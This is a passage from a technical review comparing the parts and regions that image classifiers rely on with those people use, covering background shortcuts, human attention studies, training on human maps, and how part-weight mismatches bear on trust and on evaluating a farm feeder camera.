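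Even these drops don't prove that the background caused the errors. Polar bears on grass may also be dirtier, farther away or in unusual poses, which would make them harder for any model to classify. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* by cutting out the animals and placing them on plain grey. If the background were the whole cause, the gap between the two sets should have disappeared. For one large CLIP model, it fell by roughly four tenths, from 15.0 points to 8.5, and some of that may be due to cropping, which also made distant animals larger. For a different model, which received the outline as a hint but whose input still included the background, the gap fell only from 17.0 points to 15.2.

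Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion with heat maps. They traced 6.23% of errors to the background in the easier set and 7.26% in the harder one. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. This is weaker evidence than the cut-out test, because a heat map can't show the effect of something that isn't there. If a model mislabels a bear because the usual snow is missing, the map may still be bright over the bear.

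In a more direct experiment, Agarwal and colleagues took photographs from 33 classes, including some vehicles, and used an image-editing program to place each object on 20 different backgrounds. Accuracy dropped by 23.78 points on average, but some classes were hardly affected and others lost more than 50 points. The editing program may have altered some of the objects too, but differences this large between classes suggest that CLIP relies on backgrounds for some animals and objects and not for others.

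Removing a suspected shortcut can also help to identify it, because removing a useful cue would normally lower accuracy. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) describes a model that finds its own parts. One of them had captured indoor scenery, probably because the cats in the training pictures were often indoors. Removing that part raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 78.8% to 81.7%, while removing any other part lowered accuracy or made no difference.

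### Agreement with people proves little by itself

Agreement with people's weights does not show that a heat-map method is faithful to the network. A method that highlights faces regardless of what the network uses could give weights that match people's exactly, even if the network recognises horses by grass.

Disagreement does not prove error either, as the clay court shows, and may even be a sign that the explanation is faithful. In the restroom picture, an accurate heat map has to differ from people's because the model relied on the wrong part of the image. A method that moved the bright area to the urinals would match people's maps better but hide the reason for the mistake.

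A low correlation between a network's heat maps and human attention maps is poor evidence that the network ignores the parts people use. In Shen's study, the human and GLIMPSE maps correlated at only 0.25. Yet removing the 30% of each picture that people had attended to most reduced the model's confidence slightly more than removing the 30% that GLIMPSE ranked highest. The average remaining confidence was 0.589 for the human maps and 0.617 for GLIMPSE. The model evidently depended on much of what people attended to, even where its heat maps highlighted other regions.

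### When a rejected cue is a warning

There is still good reason to be suspicious of a cue that people reject, even when the classifier is accurate. The CLIP model recognised nearly 98% of polar bears on snow, so anyone who tested it only on such pictures would have seen no problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that CLIP correctly identified a water ouzel (a bird that lives by streams) from the surrounding water. People know that a bear is still a bear when it leaves the snow. When they reject a cue, they may be using knowledge that the test photographs don't contain, so high accuracy on those photographs doesn't show that they are wrong. Shen also cites studies in which models that attended to the same places as people tended to be more accurate.

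This argument is strong when people can name a realistic situation in which the cue would be missing or misleading, and the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs. Snow behind a bear meets both conditions, as does a copyright tag. A network that relies on such a cue should count as unreliable until somebody tests it without the cue. The more tolerant view holds when the cue belongs to the thing being recognised, and the network stays accurate when the surroundings, pose and source of the pictures change. People may also use a cue less than the network does without rejecting it.

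People in the mammal study ranked shape third of four, ahead of the legs, so they didn't reject it. Shape also belongs to the animal and not to its surroundings. It is therefore more likely to be a valid cue than a shortcut, but an edge drawing records the animal's pose as well as its build. If most of the cats were curled up and most of the horses stood side-on, the network could have learned poses instead of species. Testing it on photographs of standing cats and of horses lying down would show which it had learned.

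## How common the disagreement is and whether training removes it

Wang and Zhu compared one network with one group of people. Larger studies, some of them older, have compared hundreds of networks with people, and most found that the two rely most on different regions of a picture. But the apparent size of the disagreement depends heavily on how it is measured, and very few of these studies looked at named parts.

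### The first comparisons

In 2017, Linsley and colleagues compared heat maps from VGG16 with human maps from their Clicktionary game, in which one player reveals regions of a picture to help another name it. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the class score among the pixels, gave maps that had a correlation of 0.33 with the human ones. Sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strongly each pixel affects the answer, gave 0.03. Class activation mapping gave 0.10 in one round and 0.06 in another, even though the researchers had chosen its parameters to match the human maps as closely as possible. Maps from two random halves of the players had a correlation of at least 0.79 with each other.

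VGG16 was far from people by every method, but the gap between 0.33 and 0.03 comes from the methods alone.

In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) compared how people and networks ranked the same image regions. They took 300 ImageNet photographs that three networks had all classified correctly and cut each into 50 segments that roughly followed the edges in the picture. Online workers saw each photograph with its label and clicked the segments that helped them identify the object, most important first. SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, ranked the same segments by their importance to the networks.

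People chose about 18 of the 50 segments on easy pictures, so randomly chosen segments would match their choices about 36% of the time. Among the five segments that SHAP ranked highest for each network, people had also chosen 89% for Inception-V3 and 87% for Inception-ResNet-V2, but only 43% for VGG19. The two networks that agreed most with people were also more accurate than VGG19, though three networks are weak evidence of a trend. The results do show that agreement on the most important regions can be high.

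In a second experiment, 309 other workers tried to name the object as segments appeared one at a time, either in the order people had chosen or in a network's order. After five segments, workers had recognised 62 of the 300 objects with Inception-ResNet-V2's order and 33 with the human order. For a picture of a kimono, people had selected the garment itself, while the networks also picked the faces and hands of the women wearing it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may use more of the context than they report, but also note that nobody had asked the first group to choose segments that would help someone else. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat people's stated choices as the correct answer.

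The study closest to named parts concerned wild animals. Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019), in *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, trained VGG-16 on photographs of 20 African species from automatic cameras in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique. The full set had 111,467 images, and the network classified 87.5% of the test images correctly. The researchers then used a version of Grad-CAM to find the details that mattered most in nine pictures of each species, and compared these with the features that trained observers use. They scored the overlap with the Dice coefficient:

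Dice = 2 × (features on both lists) / (features on the network's list + features on the human list).

If the network's list has four features and the human list has five, with three on both, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. The average over the 20 species was 0.69. For baboons, the network focused on faces and tails. For impalas, it focused on the black streaks on the rear, which observers also use, and on some black spots near the hind legs that were not on the human list.

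The comparison was informal. Four of the authors judged which features matched, and agreement between two of them was enough for a match. The score also does not reflect how much each feature matters. The 2018 preprint, *A comparison of visual features used by humans and machines*, described the features as similar in "most, but not all, cases", while the published version says only "some cases".

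The network also used the background. The unit in its last convolutional layer that was most informative about porcupines responded to palm plants, and the next most informative responded to quills. Many reedbuck pictures came from a single camera and had the same scenery. The researchers split the images at random, so the test pictures shared this scenery, and testing on them could not reveal that the network relied on the background.

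### Accuracy and alignment in 84 networks

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* used the much larger ClickMe collection to test whether better networks are more like people. For each ImageNet photograph, the researchers calculated the gradient of the network's output with respect to every pixel and correlated the resulting map with the players' average map. The scores below give this correlation as a percentage of the agreement between two halves of the players.

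DenseNet121, the most human-like of the 84 networks, scored 38% for alignment with people. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, had an alignment score of 22%, the same as BagNet33, which classified only 63.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly. Replacing the ClickMe maps with those from Clicktionary showed a similar trade-off.

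Pixel gradients are weak evidence for this conclusion because they are noisy and a closely related method did badly in the FunnyBirds tests. Alignment could fall because newer designs have noisier gradients, even if they rely on the same regions as older ones.

A second test avoided this problem by measuring behaviour. The researchers showed 199 people 100 pictures with animals and 100 without. Each picture revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had found important, with noise in place of the rest. Each picture stayed on screen for 400 milliseconds, and people had 550 milliseconds after it appeared to press a key for "animal" or "not animal". The networks saw the same pictures, and a network's answer counted as "animal" if the most probable of its 1,000 labels was an animal.

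The researchers plotted accuracy against the share of important pixels visible. They normalised the curves, because people in a hurry make mistakes even when they can see everything, and then compared the networks' curves with people's. They again found a trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and similarity to people, and BagNet33 was the most human-like network.

BagNet33 adds up evidence from small patches regardless of how they are arranged. People don't recognise objects this way, since they do much worse when an object's overall shape is broken up. The normalisation also removes differences in overall accuracy, so a weak network can have a very human-like curve. The test is decent evidence that a more accurate network isn't necessarily more human-like, but it doesn't show that BagNet33 recognises objects the way people do.

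### Newer networks

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) extended the comparison to hundreds of networks. On a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per picture, 111 of them were about as accurate as people and four were better. Alignment with the ClickMe maps rose with accuracy at first, peaked with a ResNet trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny pixel changes designed to fool a network), and then dropped steeply.

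That peak may partly result from how it was measured. Training against adversarial attacks makes a network less sensitive to small changes in pixels, which tends to make its gradients smoother and its heat maps cleaner. But the researchers found a similar rise and fall in how well networks predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. This test doesn't use heat maps, so noisy gradients can't explain the whole pattern. However, predicting brain activity doesn't show which parts of an animal a network relies on.

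The rise and fall may also explain part of the conflict with Zhang and colleagues, who found that more accurate networks were closer to people. A study of a few older networks could easily catch only the rising side of the curve. They also used a ranking of 50 segments, which is much coarser than a map of pixel gradients.

The conflict with studies of behaviour is harder to resolve. Linsley and colleagues themselves cite work in which more accurate networks made errors more like people's. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, tested networks of several generations on photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places. In one experiment, 25 people sorted 600 pictures into ten categories. They were right 86% of the time when a picture appeared for 50 milliseconds and 92% when it appeared for 200. CoCa, a recent model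 trained on images and text, was the most accurate network and roughly matched people at 200 milliseconds. In a later experiment, it was also the only network whose results fell in the same order as people's.

These findings don't contradict the map studies, because similar answers are only weak evidence that a person and a network give similar weight to each part. Both might mistake a husky for a wolf, the person because of its face and the network because of its fur or the snow.

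### Human gaze and vision-language models

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, June 2026) appears to show much better agreement. The researchers tracked the eyes of 49 people looking at 200 photographs, each with at least one person in it. One group described the scene, and the other described what someone in the picture was paying attention to. The researchers compared people's gaze with the attention weights of captioning models. These numbers determine how strongly each patch of the picture feeds into the next word.

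The study tested four small models trained by the researchers and two larger ones, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B. The scores are percentages of the average correlation between two people.

| | Attention task | Description task |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the four small models | 89% | 89% |
| Worst of the four small models | 57% | 48% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% |
| Average gaze map from the other photographs | 74% | 94% |
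| Outlines of the people in the picture | 98% | 80% |

Simple baselines did as well as the models. The average gaze map from the other photographs, which mostly reflects people's habit of looking near the middle, matched Molmo's 94%. After Christian and colleagues corrected for this habit, Molmo still reached 89% on the description task, but the best small model dropped from 89% to 54%. That small model had spread its attention over about 195 of the 196 patches in each picture, while people concentrated on roughly 18 to 26. It still scored well because a rank correlation uses only the order of the patches.

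Molmo has 784 attention heads, which are separate sets of attention weights, and its score comes from the head that best matched human gaze. The researchers chose that head on some photographs and scored it on others, so the match is not just a chance result of picking the best of 784. But this is evidence about only one head, and the caption may depend mainly on the other 783.

We can't conclude that vision-language models agree with people far better than classifiers do. The table below compares three of the studies.

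| | Human map | Network map | Network with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues, Clicktionary | Average over players | Relevance propagation, VGG16 | 0.33 | 0.79–0.88 |
| *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* | Average over players | Pixel gradients, DenseNet121 | about 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Christian and colleagues | One person's gaze | One attention head, Molmo, description task | 0.23 | 0.25 |

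DenseNet121 and Molmo have almost the same raw correlation with people, but DenseNet121 scores 38% and Molmo 94% because they are measured against different levels of human agreement, shown in the last column. Averages over many players agree well with each other, while two individuals looking at a picture agree only weakly, so Molmo's standard is much easier to reach. The tasks also differ, since people describing a scene look at many things they would not need to name an animal.

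### Training a network on human maps

If the disagreement arises because nothing in ordinary training favours human-like weights, adding human maps to the training should reduce it. The 84-network study tried this with a method called the neural harmonizer, which adds a term to the usual loss:

1. Calculate the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel. This gives the network's map, g.
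2. Make several smaller, blurrier copies of g and of the human map, h, so that the comparison covers both fine detail and rough location.
3. Standardise every copy by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Replace negative values with zero, so that only regions of above-average importance count.
5. Measure the distance between the two maps at each size and add up the distances.
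6. Add the ordinary classification loss and a small penalty for large parameters.

As a formula, this is

Loss = λ₁ Σ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(h))⁺‖ + Loss_classification + λ₂ Σ θ²,

where Pᵢ makes the copy at size i, z standardises it, the plus sign keeps the positive values, θ stands for the network's parameters, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the added terms count.

Suppose a map has only four locations: head, torso, legs and grass. The human values are 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the network's are 0.1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. Steps 3 and 4 turn the human map into 1.73, 0, 0, 0 and the network's into 0, 1.73, 0, 0. The distance is √(1.73² + 1.73²), or about 2.45. If training moves the network's peak to the head, its values become 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the distance falls to zero. The human values are still ten times as large, but standardising makes the loss depend on a map's pattern and not on its scale.

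The researchers trained four networks this way on ImageNet, applying the map term only to photographs that had a ClickMe map. A vision transformer's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% (raw correlations of about 0.19 and about 0.48), and its accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. VGG16 and ResNet-50 also became more aligned and more accurate, while EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned but hardly more accurate. For VGG16 and ResNet-50, the same training without the map term only matched the published accuracy, so the human maps probably caused their accuracy gains.

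This result makes it hard to argue that accurate networks must disagree with people. At least for these designs, ordinary training doesn't produce the more human-like solution, even though that solution is no less accurate.

In April 2026, Knights reported a similar attempt with a standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The human maps came from the SALICON collection of mouse movements. Only the attention layers, about a third of the parameters, could change. The loss was

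Loss = Loss_distill + λ · Loss_KL.

The KL term penalised differences between the model's attention map and the human map. The distillation term penalised any change in the model's final summary of the picture, the numbers it uses to choose a label. Knights also trained a control model on the same human maps, each paired with the wrong photograph.

The tuned model matched human maps better than the original and the control did on all five measures. The original gave slightly more attention per pixel to large objects than to small ones. People do the opposite, and after tuning so did the model. Tuning also strengthened the model's preference for people and animals over other objects, but only from 0.021 to 0.029, compared with 0.077 for humans. Accuracy stayed the same on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on distorted ones and on ObjectNet, which Kul and Wills used.

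The same approach failed with ResNet-50. Its correlation with human maps fell from 0.39 to 0.11, and its accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Knights suggests that transformers are easier to align because their attention is separate from the rest of the processing. That may be true of this procedure, but the harmonizer worked on ResNet-50 and VGG16, so convolutional networks can also become more human-like.

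### Changing concepts or the way a network looks

Two other approaches don't use human maps. Xiong looks for classes that a network often confuses and builds a small, readable model that uses short phrases such as "oval petals" to imitate how the network chooses between them. A phrase counts as harmful if it lowers the score of the correct class or raises the score of a wrong one. The method deletes the worst phrases from the small model, then trains the original network to imitate the corrected version.

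Across five image collections, the largest gain in accuracy was 2.64 percentage points. On the CUB birds, the three networks gained between 0.26 and 0.65 points. The method works with named properties, so it is closer to part weights than a heat map is. But it counts a concept as harmful if it causes errors, whether or not people would reject it. If a network recognises horses by grass and is usually right, the method leaves that concept in place. The results don't show whether the corrected networks are any closer to people in what they rely on.

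The other approach changes how the network views a picture. *EVA* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) uses a short series of glimpses, each sharp at the centre and coarse around it. It learns where to look only from whether its final label is correct. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, EVA reached 79.77% accuracy, compared with 78.00% for an ordinary ResNet-18. Its sequence of glimpses also resembled human eye movements more closely than those of most earlier glimpse-based networks.

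Pan and colleagues also found a trade-off, since a version with a stronger, pretrained image-processing component matched human gaze better but was less accurate, at 76.14%. The design is attractive because the glimpses limit what the network can use. If no glimpse falls directly on a horse's legs, their fine detail can't affect the answer, although the coarse surround may still show that the legs are there.

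### Did the decision change, or only the map?

A heat map made from gradients can change a lot while the network's decisions stay almost the same. Suppose a network's score is 2x, where x measures how much of the head is visible. Adding 0.01 × sin(100x) never changes the score by more than 0.01, but at x = 0 it raises the gradient from 2 to 3, because the slope of the added term there is 0.01 × 100 = 1. Covering the head would have almost the same effect as before, yet the heat map would show the head as 50% more important.

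Real training might not find such a trick, but a loss that rewards the right map doesn't rule it out. Knights' procedure gives particular reason for doubt because one of its two terms keeps the model's final summary of each picture close to the original, and the part of the model that turns this summary into a label was frozen. The training was therefore designed to change the attention map while keeping the decision the same, and if it succeeded, we would expect accuracy to stay unchanged, as it did. If the model had shifted its reliance from backgrounds to objects, its accuracy on ObjectNet might well have risen, since the objects there appear in unfamiliar surroundings.

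Knights argues that the reversed preference for small objects is too large a change to result from simple copying. The reasoning is unclear, because the human maps used in training contain that preference, and a model that learned to reproduce them would acquire it.

The evidence for the harmonizer is better. Harmonised networks, especially the vision transformer, also became more human-like on the timed animal test, which was not part of their training. Linsley, Feng and Serre add that such networks respond to adversarial attacks more as people do and better predict the activity of monkey neurons. The training must therefore have changed the networks' processing as well as their maps. But the timed test shows only that a harmonised network uses the important regions in a more human-like way when they are visible, not that it has stopped relying on everything else.

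To test whether training changed what the network relies on or only its heat map, a researcher could cover the head, torso, legs and background in new photographs and compare the network's responses before and after training. Suppose covering the head originally lowers the score by 2 and covering the background lowers it by 6, and after training the heat map is brightest over the head. If the drops are still 2 and 6, only the map has changed, but if they are now 6 and 2, the network has also come to rely more on the head than on the background.

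The comparison should include a third copy of the network, trained for just as long on mismatched human maps, as in Knights' control. Otherwise, a change might be due to the extra training alone. Testing all three copies on animals in unusual places, such as polar bears on grass, would provide a further check. A network that has come to rely on the bear should lose less accuracy there than it did before.

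### From regions to named parts

Most of this evidence concerns pixels, patches or segments, and it can't be converted directly into weights for head, torso and legs, because two maps can correlate poorly and still agree perfectly about parts. Suppose people mark only a cat's eyes and a network's heat map is bright only over the ears. The maps hardly overlap, so their correlation is low, but both give the head a weight of 1.

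In the ClickMe results, people and networks disagree in the same direction as in the mammal study. Players mostly chose animals' faces and left out the surroundings, while the networks' maps included more context. This fits with people giving the head twice the weight that Wang and Zhu's network gave it, but it doesn't show whether a twofold difference is typical. The wildlife study compared named features, but it counted matches and did not measure weights.

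Much of the data needed to answer these questions directly already exists. ClickMe and PartImageNet both use photographs from ImageNet. For any photograph in both collections, a researcher could add up the values of ClickMe's human importance map inside PartImageNet's outlines of the head, body, feet and tail. Covering each outlined part in turn would show how much the network relies on it. Comparing an ordinary network with a harmonised version of it, trained on human maps, would show how common the disagreement about parts is and whether that training reduces it.

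## Deciding what a mismatch means for trust and transparency

Someone who finds that a network and people give different weight to an animal's parts still has to decide whether to use the network. It deserves trust for a task if its mistakes there will be rare enough, given the harm each one would do. Whether people will actually trust it is a separate question, because their trust may not match its reliability. Knowing the part weights helps answer both questions but isn't enough to answer either.

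### What makes people trust a network

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) explains that researchers measure trust with questionnaires or through behaviour, such as how often people agree with wrong outputs. The two measures can give different results. According to *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of how people respond to human-like agents such as robots, participants tended to report more trust in an agent that looked more human, but did not always trust its advice more in practical tasks. Human-like part weights might have a similar effect, though a robot's looks differ greatly from a classifier's weights.

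Explanations can also raise reported trust too far. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marked arousals, which are brief awakenings, in sleep recordings. They rated their trust in an AI system at 8.8 on average when it explained its marks and 7.3 when it did not. They rated their own marks at 8.4. The paper concludes that some of this trust was misplaced.

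People seem to like explanations that mention parts. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound. They showed each user four kinds of explanation: heat maps, example photographs, lists of concepts, and prototypes, which match regions of the photograph to typical parts of a species. Users preferred the concepts and prototypes, which they found similar to human reasoning. They wanted explanations to help them decide when to believe the app, learn to identify birds themselves, take better photographs and give feedback to the developers. But the researchers had no access to Merlin's models and made up the explanations, so the users' preference can't have depended on whether the explanations accurately described how Merlin identifies birds.

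In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when explanations are wrong. They had 136 people each identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and an explanation. By design, half the answers were wrong, and half the explanations did not fit the species the AI had named. For some participants the explanation was a sentence about the bird's features, and for others it was three photographs of supposedly similar birds.

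The most worrying result concerns the 83 participants who did well on an initial bird test. When these experts named a bird correctly and then saw the AI give a wrong answer, they kept their own answer only 29% of the time if the three photographs fitted the AI's answer, compared with 57% if the photographs did not. Three consistent photographs of the wrong species apparently made the wrong answer look right, but sentences did not have this effect.

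Telling people how good an explanation is can reduce the problem. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge, without seeing a picture, whether a vision-language model had correctly answered a question about it. The researchers scored each of the model's explanations by how many of its visual details another model could confirm and how well it ruled out other answers. Showing people a single score that combined the two made their judgements 11.1 percentage points more accurate and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points.

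People's opinion of an image region is also a poor guide to how useful it is to a network. Müller, Thoß and colleagues, in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, reduced 60 photographs of objects, rooms and landscapes to the most important 5% of their area. They selected this 5% in four ways: from where people looked, from outlines that people drew, and from two heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, applied to a ResNet-152. In two experiments with 24 people each, participants decided whether a fragment matched a label such as "lighthouse". In a third, 32 people rated how well each fragment showed its category. The network then classified the same fragments. These are the results for the objects, which were lighthouses and windmills:

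| Source of the fragment | People's rating (out of 10) | People's errors, first experiment | Right label among the network's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 9.4 | 3.1% | 35% |
| Drawing | 9.7 | 4.2% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 6.7 | 11.9% | 30% |
| XRAI | 8.6 | 9.2% | 50% |

People did about equally well with regions chosen by gaze and regions chosen by drawing, but the network did far better with the drawn regions. It even did better with them than with the regions the two methods had identified as important to its own decisions. Shen's results for Qwen-VL 2.5 were consistent with this. The evidence is limited to 20 photographs of objects, and black masks covered the rest of each picture, which may have lowered the network's performance. The gaze regions were also scattered blobs, which probably lowered it further.

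None of these experiments varied how human-like a network's attention was and measured the effect on trust. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier finding that heat maps that make no sense to people can cause distrust even when the network classifies well. A direct test would give two groups of people the same labels from the same network, show one group heat maps that resemble human ones and the other maps that don't, and record how often each group accepts right and wrong labels. If the human-like maps made people accept right and wrong labels more often by the same amount, they would increase trust without making people better at judging when the network is right.

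### Transparent features and a transparent decision

Wang and Zhu describe both learning and inference in their mammal network as transparent, but the word can apply to features or to decisions. Features are transparent if a person can tell what each one represents. A decision is transparent if a person can tell how the features lead to the label, well enough to predict the label for a new photograph. The mammal network's features are fairly transparent, since it can draw its head feature clearly. But someone who sees that drawing will probably assume that the head counts most, as it does for people, and the drawing does not correct this assumption.

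People can feel sure about a feature they have misunderstood, so even the transparency of features needs testing. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 377 people shown pictures that strongly activated a feature of a vision model. Some participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture. Others described the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Among six models, DINOv2 had the highest average confidence (3.68) but the lowest clicking score (71, where chance is 50). An ordinary supervised model of similar size scored 86, with slightly lower confidence.

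Even a model with readable features can make decisions that its users don't expect. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested a concept bottleneck model with 12 dermatology doctors. For each of ten photographs of skin, the model gave a diagnosis and rated concepts such as "plaque" and "scale" from 0 to 1. The doctors could change these ratings and see whether the diagnosis changed.

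The doctors made 93 changes to the concepts. Of these, 44 switched a concept between present and absent, but only 14 altered the diagnosis. Although the changes tended to make the concepts more accurate, they mostly did not improve the model's diagnoses. The doctors could read the concepts, but the model did not combine them as the doctors would have.

Furby and colleagues also report over-trust when doctors left the ratings unchanged. All 12 doctors could change the ratings, but only seven did. In the 88 answers without changes, doctors agreed with the model's diagnosis 81.8% of the time, although the model was right on only 70% of the photographs. In the 32 answers with changes, they agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time. The comparison is between answers, not between two groups of doctors. The doctors may have left the ratings alone when the diagnosis looked right, in which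 case the higher agreement would come from easier cases. This possibility weakens the evidence for over-trust.

In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Players who saw the model's concepts, such as the total value of their cards, made better moves than players who saw only its suggestions. With the more accurate of two models, they made the best move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only suggestions. Players agreed with the model more often on moves where they had changed the concepts (86.7%, against 77.1% on other moves), but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

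The most direct test of a transparent decision is to ask people to predict it. Colin, Fel and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), did this with 1,150 people online. Participants studied five pictures with the network's labels and heat maps, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures without heat maps. They did this three times. A comparison group never saw heat maps. The usefulness of an explanation after K training pictures is

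Utility-K = (accuracy of people trained with explanations) / (accuracy of people trained without them).

A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. For Grad-CAM, the results after 15 training pictures were:

| Task | Without heat maps | With Grad-CAM | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 84.1% | 1.34 |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 1.05 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 54.1% | 0.92 |

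Grad-CAM helped people a great deal with the huskies and wolves, because that network relied on the background and the maps showed it. Some other methods helped significantly with the leaves, but none did with the foxes. According to the researchers, this is because a heat map shows where the network finds its evidence but not what that evidence is. If the map is bright over the ears of both foxes, people still don't know whether the network responds to the ears' length, outline or colour. The methods that scored best on faithfulness weren't the most useful to people, so people may still struggle to predict the network's decision from a faithful map.

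Part weights have the same limitation. People can't tell from a weight of 0.33 for shape which shapes the mammal network associates with a cow. To test whether the weights help, an evaluator could show them to one group and not to another, then ask both groups to predict the network's labels for new photographs. Half of the photographs should be ones the network gets wrong, because otherwise people could do well just by naming the animal.

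### Why a mismatch can justify caution

People who supervise a network have to anticipate its failures, and they are likely to think first of situations they would find difficult themselves. A farmer may doubt the network's label when a post hides a horse's head. But a network that relies on the outline of the body might fail when the horse wears a winter rug, which wouldn't confuse the farmer.

The husky experiment supports this argument. Half of the network's answers in the examples were wrong, which should have been a strong hint that it was not relying on the animals. Yet after five examples, people without heat maps correctly predicted its answers 55.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Ten more examples helped only a little. People with Grad-CAM heat maps predicted correctly 77.6% of the time after the first five examples.

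People can sometimes learn to predict a network's answers without heat maps. In the leaf experiment by Colin, Fel and colleagues, participants without heat maps predicted the answers correctly 78.6% of the time by the end, even though they had no training in botany and the researchers had chosen leaves that shape alone could not separate. Practice with a network's answers can therefore make up for some of the mismatch, provided the examples include its mistakes.

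### Why a mismatch can be useful

A person and a network can correct each other only on pictures that one gets right and the other gets wrong. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from people and 13 networks on the very small pictures of CIFAR-10. One network was right on 84.96% of the pictures and one set of human labels on 81.88%, but at least one of the two was right on 95.82%. Both were wrong on the other 4.18%, compared with the 2.7% (15.04% × 18.12%) expected if their errors were unrelated, so the errors overlapped only moderately. The same network and a second, more accurate one were both wrong on 7.66%, about five times the share expected if their errors were unrelated.

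Nobody knows in advance whether the network or the person is right. Liu and colleagues therefore took the network's answer when its confidence was high and the person's answer otherwise. This raised accuracy by 5.09 points to 90.05%, while using the best second network instead of a person added only 2.37 points. But a majority vote among three people reached 90.97% without any network, so asking two more people would have worked about as well. Combining the vote with the network gave 93.15%.

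Some of the human errors probably came from careless online workers rather than a different way of seeing. Liu and colleagues also did not measure part weights. It is plausible that people and networks make different errors because they rely on different parts, but these results don't show it.

In the bird study, the benefit depended on the person's expertise. Experts' accuracy rose from about 48% to 57% with sentences and from 46% to 55% with example photographs, while the AI alone was right half the time. Non-experts' accuracy rose much more, from 6% to 46% with sentences, but was still lower than the AI's. Both groups gained from the AI's correct answers, but only the experts knew enough to do better than they would have by accepting every answer.

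The arguments for caution and for usefulness can both hold because they apply to different ways of combining a person's judgment with the network's. Under the confidence rule, nobody has to foresee where the network will fail, so a mismatch does little harm and may help. When a person decides whether to overrule the network, an unfamiliar cue makes that decision harder. The confidence rule can still fail, because a network that relies on a shortcut may be confident and wrong. Different part weights are therefore a reason to test how well the person and the network perform together rather than assume they will perform well.

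### A procedure for evaluators

Suppose a farm wants a camera to control a feeder. Some cattle feed contains additives that can kill horses, so the feeder must open for cows and stay shut for horses. The evaluator can proceed in four steps:

1. Establish the cause of the mismatch. Measure the weights again by covering parts in new photographs. If the difference disappears, it should play no role in the decision. If the network relies on a shortcut, such as the wall of the cowshed, retrain it or use it only where the shortcut can't mislead it. If the cause remains unclear, treat the cue as a possible shortcut in the next step.
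2. Test on images from the intended use. These should come from the feeder's own camera and include rain, darkness, horses in rugs and cows with their heads out of view. If a person will check the labels, test the person alone, the network alone and the two together.
3. Weigh the cost of errors. A poisoned horse is far worse than a cow that has to wait for its meal, so an overall accuracy figure is not enough. Count the two kinds of error separately.
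4. Report the weights, the suspected cause, the test conditions and the errors, including the conditions that the test did not cover.

Steps 2 and 3 may require more pictures than people expect. If a network makes no mistakes on n independent pictures of horses, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), which is 1% for 300 pictures. If horses come to the feeder ten times a day, a 1% error rate would allow one dangerous feeding every ten days.

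The feeder should open only if

P(horse) × (cost of poisoning) < P(cow) × (cost of a late meal).

If a poisoning is 5,000 times as bad as a late meal, the probability that the animal is a horse has to be below about 0.02% before giving the feed is worth the risk. A network's output probabilities are rarely reliable at that level, so the farm would need another safeguard, such as an electronic ear tag. The same network might be adequate for sorting the farm's photo album, because correcting a wrong label takes a second.

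*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* makes a related distinction between systems that people consult case by case and systems to which they hand over a whole task. People can consult a system case by case for the album, but the feeder clearly requires handing over the whole task. The mammal network, with 82% accuracy, would be unsuitable for the feeder even if its part weights matched people's exactly.

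### A statement for the mammal table

Even "the network relies less on the head than people do" claims more than the mammal table can support, because the features may leak and people's weights come from a ranking. A statement that stays within the data could read:

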